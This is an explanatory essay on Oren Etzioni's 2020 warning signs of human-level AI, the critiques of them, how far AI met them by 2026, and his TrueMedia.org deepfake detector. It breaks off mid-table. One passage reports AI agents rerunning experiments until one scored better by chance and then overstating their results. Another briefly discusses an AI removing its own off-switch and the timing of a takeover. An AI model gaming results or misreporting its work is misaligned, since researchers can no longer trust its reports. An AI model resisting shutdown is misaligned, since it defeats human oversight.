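# Oren Etzioni on the warning signs of AGI and on AI misuse, 2020 to 2026

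## Etzioni's 2020 essay on the warning signs of human-level AI

Oren Etzioni is a computer scientist known for his work on web search, online comparison shopping and machine reading. He taught at the University of Washington and until 2022 led the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up. He was a prominent sceptic of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. In February 2020 he proposed naming in advance the achievements that would show human-level AI to be approaching, and treating the danger as hypothetical until one of them happened.

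Human-level AI here means AI with roughly the breadth and versatility of human intelligence. Most later writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across most tasks. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that such a system could do enormous harm and that people should start working on the problem well in advance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defended the same position. Neither assumes that the machine would be malicious. Allan Dafoe and Russell explained in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the danger lies in deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because its effects may be unpredictable and irreversible.

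Etzioni had been on the other side of the debate since at least 2014, when SeekingEternity (2014), a user of the forum LessWrong, linked to his article "AI will empower us, not exterminate us". (A commenter there recalled that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, though it did not deal with AGI.) Dafoe and Russell were answering a later article of his, which relied on a survey of AI researchers. In his response, Etzioni maintained that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, and in the 2020 essay he tried to describe what that data would look like. In an October interview for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (Stanford HAI, 2020), he told the philosopher John Etchemendy that he had grown tired of the speculative back and forth, in which one side kept saying that it could happen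 in five years and the other could not prove that it wouldn't.

### How the argument runs

In "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", a February 2020 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni sets aside whether superintelligence could be catastrophic and asks what would alert people that it was near. He compares the warning signs to the canaries in coal mines, which bad air killed before it killed the miners. In his analogy, a canary collapses when an AI program develops a "fundamental new capability". To serve as a warning, he says, the achievement must come before human-level AI, and it must also mark an inflection point for the whole field.

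Etzioni does not count the Turing test as a warning sign because a machine that passed it would show that human-level AI had already arrived. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine has reached human-level intelligence when a person cannot tell it from a human in conversation. Etzioni notes that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly after that point. Etchemendy objected that the programs that had done well in such tests did so by tricks like changing the subject, so a pass need not show intelligence at all. Etzioni agreed about the tests that people actually run, but said he had meant a careful and comprehensive one, which he would begin by giving the machine the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays. On that reading, he excludes only a very demanding Turing test, and lesser tests of conversation could still be warning signs.

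Etzioni rejects success at games as a warning sign for a different reason. AI had beaten strong human players at Go, poker and the video game Quake 3, but he credits most of the achievement to the people who framed each problem and designed its solution. He sees AlphaGo's defeat of the human Go champions as a victory for the team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, but its scope had not broadened substantially since 2017. If the machine had supplied the intelligence, the next problem should not have taken years of further human work.

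He extends the point to machine learning in general, a term he considers a misnomer. He compares the machine to a baby penguin, which eats fish that its parents have caught and digested. People define the problem, choose how to represent it and prepare the data, and the machine travels only the "last mile", a superhuman search for statistical patterns. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a point-by-point critique on LessWrong, objects that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, needed little spoon-feeding because its makers simply trained it on a large part of the internet. This weakens the penguin comparison on data preparation but leaves the rest of Etzioni's claim standing, since OpenAI's researchers still chose the task of predicting text.

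### The four signs

The sign that follows most directly from this argument is **AI that formulates its own learning problems**. Etzioni's example is a teenager who wants to drive in order to be independent of their parents. The teenager makes a plan (driver's ed, practice at weekends), picks a specific target (parallel parking), gathers and labels data ("The angle was wrong this time") and takes in an instructor's feedback. In October 2020 he described the same sign to Stanford HAI in technical terms. It would be met if a program could decide what it wanted to learn, label the data and formulate the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Etchemendy thought this was the best of the four signs. It is also the hardest to assess, because Etzioni did not specify how many of these steps the program must take without help, or across how wide a range of problems.

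Etzioni's next warning sign is **self-driving cars**. He argues that driving is harder than earlier AI tasks because it demands life-critical decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world and among human drivers and pedestrians. AI can fail badly in atypical situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He thinks companies should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduce accident rates, but he counts the sign as met only when cars drive at human level. A fleet with a good safety record on restricted routes would not meet that standard.

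Etzioni's criterion for **AI doctors** is breadth. AI could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy in 2020, but he discounts this as a narrow part of the job. An AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and approximate a human doctor's abilities "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances". He distinguishes this sign from the Turing test because the AI would not have to pass for human.

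The last sign is **substantive dialogue on a rich topic**, a limited version of the Turing test. To illustrate how AI fails at this, Etzioni described telling Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on bag "because it is too large", and asking for advice. Alexa replied that it did not know that one. He had adapted the sentence from computer scientist Hector Levesque's Winograd schemas, which contain an ambiguous pronoun that can only be resolved with everyday knowledge. A listener knows that "it" is the trophy because large things do not fit into small ones. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the bag, although the grammar stays the same. One reader of the LessWrong response remarked that GPT-2 had already raised the best language-model score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Another doubted that a human-level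 score would mean much, since developers can target such a rigid format, and would be more impressed by a full Turing test with an expert interrogator.

Etzioni calls the list illustrative. He thought AI in 2020 was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old child. He quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and writes that Ng is entirely correct until the canaries start dying. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* recommended the essay as a "middle path" between people who see existential risk as immediate and people who dismiss it, although its summary left out the AI doctors.

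### Whether a fallen sign leaves ample time

Waiting for a warning sign is safe only if enough time remains afterwards to act. Etzioni asserts that once a canary collapses, people will have "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off-switches and identify red lines that AI must not cross. He does not estimate how much time there will be or explain why he expects it to be ample.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debate about how to do the most good, made the weakness plain by rebuilding the argument as premises. The comment stands under a summary of the essay by Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. In paraphrase:

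- (a) The probability that human-level AI arrives within a couple of decades is trivial.
- (b) Before it arrives, signs will fall and show that it may be near.
- (c) After a sign falls, ample time will remain for off-switches and red lines.
- (d) Therefore AI poses no more than a trivial existential risk.

If (b) and (c) are true, Etzioni hardly needs (a), because a warning that always leaves enough time works whether human-level AI arrives early or late. But (c) then has to be nearly certain. The commenter pointed out that if there is a nontrivial chance that (c) is false, the risk is nontrivial too, and preparation should start before any warning sign appears.

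The LessWrong critic thought (c) was at odds with the rest of the essay. The critic accepted that AI able to frame its own learning problems, or to do the whole of a doctor's job, would mean that human-level AI was close. In that case, it is hard to see why there would be ample time. The closer an achievement is to human-level AI, the better it works as a warning sign, but the less time it leaves. Etzioni could answer that the signs will appear one after another over many years, so that the earliest leaves ample time and the later ones confirm that human-level AI is close. However, he does not put them in any order, and a sign that appeared decades early would not show that superintelligence was imminent, which was the question he began with.

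The interval has been very short at least once. Dafoe and Russell recall that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had generalised from such cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), writing that key technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists in the inner circle. A reader on the website MetaFilter countered that AI had the opposite record and had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both are right about the past, but neither pattern justifies confidence that the interval will be "ample".

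People may also be slow to act on a warning sign after it appears. Yudkowsky's essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those seated with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. If experts can dispute whether "human-level driving" or "substantive dialogue" has arrived, they may spend much of the time between the sign and human-level AI arguing about it.

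Etzioni treats designing an off-switch as a task that people can finish once they are alarmed, but nobody knew how long it would take. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *New article from Oren Etzioni* wrote that an off-switch is trivial to design if the system is not trying to avoid it, and quite hard if the AI is smart enough to know about the switch and remove it. The same commenter compared waiting for warning signs to a student deciding in August to put off an assignment due in March until it snows. Snow is a poor guide to the deadline and does not help with the assignment. The deadline could also be earlier than it looks. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date that matters is the one after which people can no longer reduce the risk. That date might fall well before any takeover, for instance if AI persuasion tools had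 already split the public into hostile camps unable to consider the problem seriously.

### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Etzioni also argues that preparing now would be irrational in any case. He attributes to Bostrom the view that people must plan for very improbable disasters as though they were inevitable, because the stakes make the likelihood unimportant. He likens this to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century philosopher who held that people should act as if the Christian God exists, since the alternative risks an everlasting hell. Etzioni replies by imagining an anti-Christian God who promises everlasting hell for every Christian act. That God is also improbable, but by the same reasoning people should avoid the Christian acts that Pascal's wager requires.

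A precaution that costs *c* and removes a probability *p* of a loss *L* is worth taking when *p* × *L* > *c*. If *L* is infinite, this holds for any *p* above zero, even for precautions that contradict each other. This is a sound objection to arguments from infinite stakes. The LessWrong critic answered that nobody was relying on tiny probabilities of infinite losses. The chance of human-level AI arriving soon might be small, but the critic, without giving a figure, put it well above the chance of a car accident today or of one's house burning down, and people wear seat belts and buy insurance. Dafoe and Russell had given a related figure in 2016. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

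Much of the disagreement comes from using *p* for different things. Etzioni means the probability that human-level AI arrives soon, which he considers very low. Bostrom's argument is about what happens when it arrives, however long that takes, and Dafoe and Russell quote him as saying that he is not arguing that a big breakthrough is near. An event that is likely in the long run and takes years to prepare for does not fit Pascal's wager. The critic compared Etzioni's policy to withholding money for pandemic preparation until a local epidemic breaks out. Englander, who had studied the wager at length, was more cautious. He doubted that any principled line separates improbable catastrophes that deserve attention from those that do not.

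Etzioni's remaining reason for waiting, which does not depend on Pascal, is that talk of doom distracts from existing problems, such as AI's effect on employment and discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. Neither he nor his critics tried to measure how much attention early preparation would take from other work.

Etzioni and his critics differed over when to start work, but their forecasts were closer than the tone of the debate suggests. The LessWrong critic agreed that AI would probably not learn to identify and frame its own learning problems before 2030. Another commenter observed that Etzioni's expected dates overlapped with those of most of the "alarmists".

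### From metaphor to method

The LessWrong critic had also complained that Etzioni chose his signs by intuition. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, take up his metaphor, credit his essay as their inspiration, and propose a more systematic way to choose signs. Their method has three steps: ask experts which milestones lie on the way to some major advance, map which milestones help to bring about others, and pick out those on which many others depend.

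They tried it on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average human adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They interviewed 25 experts: nine in machine learning, five in computer science who specialise in AI, three in philosophy, two each in cognitive psychology and mathematics, and one each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. They asked what deep learning, the dominant technique, would never be able to do and which of its limits other people overlooked, rather than asking for predictions. They then restated each limit as a milestone, producing 34 in all. A few of these, such as learning "in self-directed ways" and identifying the right measure of success for a complex task, come close to Etzioni's idea of AI that formulates its own learning problems.

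The milestones then became points in a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, and a point with many outgoing arrows is a candidate canary. Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve and update, shows how this works. One arrow leads into it, from compact representations, because a system cannot store raw high-dimensional input efficiently. Five lead out:

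- to reinterpreting old data, which means retrieving and altering what the system has stored;
- to learning from data that keep changing;
- to learning continuously over time;
- to acting in environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, so that the system must remember what it did;
- to reasoning by analogy, which compares a present observation with earlier ones.

The other candidate in 2020 was the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) added a third, the ability to posit things not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. They said that a canary could also be a bottleneck, meaning a milestone that must be reached before some important later one.

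These are very different from Etzioni's signs. Driving, medicine and conversation are finished applications that draw on many abilities at once, so on a graph like this one most of the arrows connected to them would point towards them. A driverless car is easy to observe, but by the time it drives like a person, the abilities behind it already exist. Flexible memory should appear earlier and leave more time, but specialists may disagree about whether a system has it.

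Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves, without the group of experts their method calls for, and present it as one of many possible mappings. They acknowledge that the arrows have no weights and that several milestones may be the same problem under different names. They also note that a good map of which milestones lead to others could help developers reach them faster. In the 2021 paper they add that warning signs are useful only if there is some delay between one milestone and the next, and that in some cases a canary capability "could lead to very rapid progress on subsequent milestones". They suggest that future graphs include time estimates, so that researchers can look for signs that leave time to respond.

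## What has happened to the four warning signs by late 2026

By December 2026 AI has met Etzioni's criterion for one of the four signs, substantive dialogue, and has partly met his criteria for the other three. It now does some of the work that each of those three describes, sometimes better than people do, but over a narrower range than his essay specified.

### Formulating learning problems

This sign requires a program to set up its own learning problem, starting with the goal. The closest thing researchers have measured is "research taste", the judgement used in choosing problems and experiments. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models, divides it into strategic taste (picking a good problem) and tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). The best evidence is about tactical taste, though Etzioni's sign mostly concerns the strategic kind.

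Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the tactical part in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on topics such as curating training data and fine-tuning models, and allowed each attempt 40 hours on one high-end chip. The model under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions from them. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

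The score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it needed less than half the expert's computing time. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

But people had written the problem and supplied the scoring function. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to Etzioni's criterion when they reran four of the tasks without telling the model how they would score its work, so it had to decide for itself what counted as progress. Both models they tried built their own evaluation data in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often assembled it from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The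 experts had known the scoring function, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who didn't know it either.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 submissions. None contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The experts did not invent anything either, so tasks of this size may not call for invention. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified one.

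Models have done much worse on larger and less defined projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match its result, which suggests that they struggle to carry out good ideas, not just to find them. The test covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence about how models would do on others.

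*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gave agents more freedom. The agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about models for tabular data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and started with hypotheses similar to the human authors', but they dropped the promising ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

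The same Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human attempts. Its skill at choosing the next experiment evidently did not carry over to judging which hypothesis deserved a proper test or when to start again. The grades warrant caution because the sample is two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also acknowledges, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that it is known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and the agents' own automated reviewers never recommended acceptance.

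None of these studies asked a model to pose the problem. A model can write one down, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when Anthropic used it to generate AI safety research proposals for TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals in which experienced researchers had judged which was better. But it is hard to tell whether the problem is a good one. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time, so there is no firm standard for judging a model.

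This sign has been partly met. Models can now gather data, devise a measure of success and choose experiments. Etzioni said in 2020 that machines were nowhere near doing these things. But a person supplied the goal in every one of these studies, whereas the teenager in Etzioni's example starts by wanting to drive.

### Self-driving cars

The criterion is human-level driving, and Etzioni said that limited deployment of safer cars would not meet it. The strongest evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

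IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is the most useful study because Waymo did not produce it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison covered 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In three of the cities, the reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's overall rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

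Waymo publishes its own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes is almost the same as the institute's. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the institute found 35% fewer crashes, but the institute's figure covers all reportable crashes, not just those with injuries. Waymo also raises its human injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes, and weights its benchmarks towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo chose them itself, so the independent result is safer to rely on.

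Both sets of numbers show that the cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, though IIHS's president, David Harkey, added the qualification "on a limited scale". Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the data come only from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A licensed driver can rent a car in an unfamiliar town and drive it home through snow. Crash rates don't measure that ability, because the company chooses where and in what conditions its cars run.

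Etzioni worried about atypical situations, and one occurred in December 2025, when a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo, the requests piled up, and cars stood still in the road until the company suspended the service. This was not dangerous driving, but human drivers got through the same junctions without remote help.

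This warning sign has been partly met. Waymo has passed Etzioni's test for deployment, which was to reduce accidents, but has not yet passed his test for the warning sign itself.

### AI doctors

The essay's criterion here is the breadth of a human doctor's work, and interviewing patients is one part of that work. Google has built a language model for that part, called AMIE, which questions patients by text and proposes diagnoses.

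*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios. Actors played the patients and did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, including several measures of communication. The format favoured AMIE, since doctors do not normally consult by text chat, and an actor with a script presents a tidier case than a real patient does.

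Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then tried AMIE on real patients, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026). One hundred adults talked to it before an appointment while a human supervisor watched, and no supervisor had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, and blinded assessors found its lists about as good as the doctors'. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The study shows that AMIE can take a history and suggest diagnoses, but it did not test whether AMIE could manage a patient alone, because every patient went on to see a doctor.

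Language models can do much worse in ordinary use than specialised systems do in trials. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group, partly because they left out important details. Those models date from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. Still, drawing out what a patient has not thought to mention is a large part of the interview Etzioni had in mind.

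In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor. The system cannot start a new treatment, the list excludes painkillers and other drugs prone to abuse, and physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The pilot gives an AI real authority, but over one of the most routine things that doctors do.

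AI systems have largely met the interviewing and diagnosing parts of the sign, but not the breadth it requires. No system discussed here examines a patient's body, or follows someone with several illnesses through months of treatment and takes responsibility for what happens. Some of that work depends on physical ability and the law as much as on intelligence. Etzioni's criterion does not separate these requirements, so the sign could remain unmet for years after AI can do the medical reasoning involved.

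### Dialogue and the Turing test

Etzioni's example for the last sign, Alexa's failure on a Winograd schema, was a poor guide to the state of research even in 2020. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) had reported 90.1% accuracy on the original Winograd schemas, well above the 71% that a LessWrong reader cited against him. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Etzioni's AI2, and it won an award at a major AI conference in the same month as his essay.

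Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the wording rather than using common sense, so they collected about 44,000 new problems and used an algorithm to filter out the ones that such patterns gave away. The best model then scored 79.1%, against 94% for people. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. By then Kocijan and colleagues had published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepts that models have beaten the test but denies that passing it demonstrates common-sense reasoning.

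The criterion was a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, and pronouns were only the example. Medical consultations are such dialogues, and specialists preferred AMIE's to those of practising doctors. A chatbot that can discuss a contract or a proof for an hour meets the criterion on any ordinary reading, even if it sometimes makes things up. This sign has appeared, arguably with GPT-4 in 2023.

Then a machine passed the Turing test as well. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and decide which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked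 ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

In the essay, Etzioni treats passing the test as proof that human-level AI has already arrived. An AI passed it in 2025, when cars still could not drive everywhere and no AI could do the whole of a doctor's job. Either human-level AI arrived before some of its early warning signs, or passing the test does not prove that it has arrived.

In October 2020, Etzioni told Stanford HAI that he meant a careful and comprehensive test, which is a good reply to Jones and Bergen. Five minutes is only enough for some small talk and a few trick questions, and the effect of the persona suggests that judges were responding to manner more than to intelligence. An expert who spent a day working methodically through unfamiliar problems would learn far more.

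Etzioni never said how long the test should last or what would count as a pass. Such terms can be set. A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews by each of three judges. The one component Etzioni named, the SAT, is no longer a useful measure, since GPT-4 scored 1410 out of 1600 in 2023. The more a test covers, the closer it comes to checking directly for every human ability. A test that broad would reliably confirm human-level AI, and Etzioni would be right to say that it gives no warning.

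### How much time is left

If one warning sign has appeared and the other three are emerging, whether Etzioni's promise of "ample time" holds depends on when human-level AI arrives. Two forecasts of that date from 2026 are decades apart.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Everyone who wrote it thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

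For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier forecasting questions.

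The dates are not directly comparable. A system could replace AI researchers while still failing at some other desk job, and the word "every" makes the institute's milestone demanding. The panel also answered about six months earlier, before TasteVal and many other developments. But beating top experts at virtually all tasks is hardly easier than beating 90th-percentile professionals, so the choice of milestone cannot explain most of the twenty-year gap. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI research will speed up once AI does more of it.

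When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on small tasks with quick feedback grows at the same rate as skill in frontier research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is a reason to doubt that models are about to match people in all areas.

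If the institute's dates are right, a society that became alarmed in 2023, when chatbots began to hold substantive conversations, would have more than twenty years to build off-switches and agree on red lines, which could fairly be called "ample" time. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, it would have had about four years, most of which have passed. The sign that Etzioni's argument depends on most would also come too late to help, because an AI that can replace the best AI researchers must already be able to choose its own research problems.

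## Leaving AI2 and building TrueMedia.org to detect election deepfakes

Etzioni was no longer running AI2 when GPT-4 and its successors began to meet his warning signs. The institute announced on 15 June 2022 that he would step down as chief executive on 30 September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He gave no reason in the statement that the Seattle news site GeekWire quoted, and he was unavailable for comment. He stayed on AI2's board, became technical director of the AI2 Incubator, which helps to start AI companies, and remained a partner at the venture capital firm Madrona.

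He later co-founded Vercept, a startup whose AI agent could read a computer screen and operate the programs on it. Anthropic bought the company in February 2026, and Vercept told its users the product would shut down within 30 days. Etzioni told GeekWire that he had made money on the deal but was disappointed to be "basically throwing in the towel" after little more than a year.

Between AI2 and Vercept he worked mostly on misuse, and in particular on people using AI to deceive voters.

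### From the forgery article to TrueMedia.org

In March 2019, before ChatGPT existed, Etzioni published "How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?" in *Harvard Business Review*. He discussed the subject again with Stanford HAI in October 2020. He said that people could no longer know whether an email, news article or recording they received was genuine, and that criminals had already used forgeries to persuade people to transfer money. He described the fabric of reality as "under siege" and wanted people to develop defences proactively. In the same conversation, he defended waiting for a canary, or warning sign, before worrying about human-level AI. That position is compatible with his concern about forgery, because forgery was already happening.

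In the summer of 2023, Etzioni joined President Biden, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a small group of AI experts to discuss what AI could do for humanity. He told Tom Standage of *The Economist* in October 2024 that he went in to pitch an exciting idea and came out "very scared about deepfakes" (Madrona, *Fakes, Deepfakes, and the search for True*). He then looked for detection tools that journalists and election officials could use, and found almost none. Intelligence agencies and large corporations had their own tools, and researchers had published models that only technical users could run. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, agreed to fund a non-profit through his foundation, Camp.org.

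Fortune (2023) quoted Etzioni that December on the coming election year: "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. TrueMedia.org launched a month later, and Etzioni gave up his seat on AI2's board to run it. In *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024), the group gave cost as the reason for the forecast. Well-funded states had once been the main source of disinformation, it said, but generative AI had made forgery cheap enough for "disinformation terrorism". When GeekWire asked about plans beyond 2024, Etzioni said the project first had to prove itself by the accuracy of its assessments during the election cycle and by their impact.

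### How the detector worked

Users pasted in a link to a social media post or uploaded an image, video or audio file. They could also tag a bot on X. If someone had already submitted the same item, the site returned the stored answer at once. Otherwise it ran the item through multiple detectors, often ten or more, which took a minute or two. Some belonged to companies such as Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity. TrueMedia.org adapted others from academic models and built six itself.

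A reporter tried the tool on air in Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024). She submitted a video in which Florida governor Ron DeSantis appeared to announce that he was dropping out of the Republican presidential primary. Five detectors examined the voice for statistical signs of synthesis. Another five examined the face for discontinuities and blending, the traces left when software merges one face into another image. The site ringed the video in red and labelled it "highly suspicious". It used yellow for less certain results. Users could look up each detector's score, and human analysts checked the results afterwards.

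Combining detectors helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are, which happens 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. Real detectors are often trained on the same data and misclassify the same clips, so the gain is usually smaller.

The tool checked only whether AI had made or altered an item. Etzioni left fact-checking to others because he thought it was a slippery slope. A genuine video with a false caption would therefore pass. Background noise and low resolution could hide a fake, while light editing could make a genuine recording look suspicious. Marketplace reported that detection services had accepted images of kissing robots and giant Neanderthals as real.

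False alarms become a bigger problem as fakes become rarer. Take 10,000 clips of which 1% are fake, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. (These figures are illustrative.) It catches 90 of the 100 fakes but also flags 990 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

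where *p* is the proportion of clips that are fake, *s* the proportion of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the proportion of genuine clips that it flags. If half the clips are fake, the same detector's alarms are correct 90% of the time. TrueMedia.org was closer to the second case, because people mostly submitted things they already suspected. A journalist with one doubtful video could learn a lot from such a tool. A social network that ran it on every post would bury its moderators in false alarms.

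### How accurate it was

In June and October 2024, Etzioni said the tool was "well above 90%" accurate on material from social media, a figure that came from TrueMedia.org itself. He was more guarded in *Start Something with Oren Etzioni* (Price, 2024), where he pointed out that 90% "still means we make plenty of errors".

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), written by the project's own researchers with Etzioni as a co-author, provides the best evidence of how hard the task was. It turned material from 2024 into a public test for detectors, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites and in 52 languages. TrueMedia.org's users had submitted much of the material, and the team added posts that X's volunteer fact-checkers had flagged as possibly manipulated. Seven people labelled each item real or fake by tracing its original source, consulting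 professional fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation, such as lips out of step with the voice. They discarded items they could not classify.

The researchers compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The open-source columns below are averages of three detectors for each medium.

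| Medium | Open-source AUC, earlier tests | Open-source AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% |
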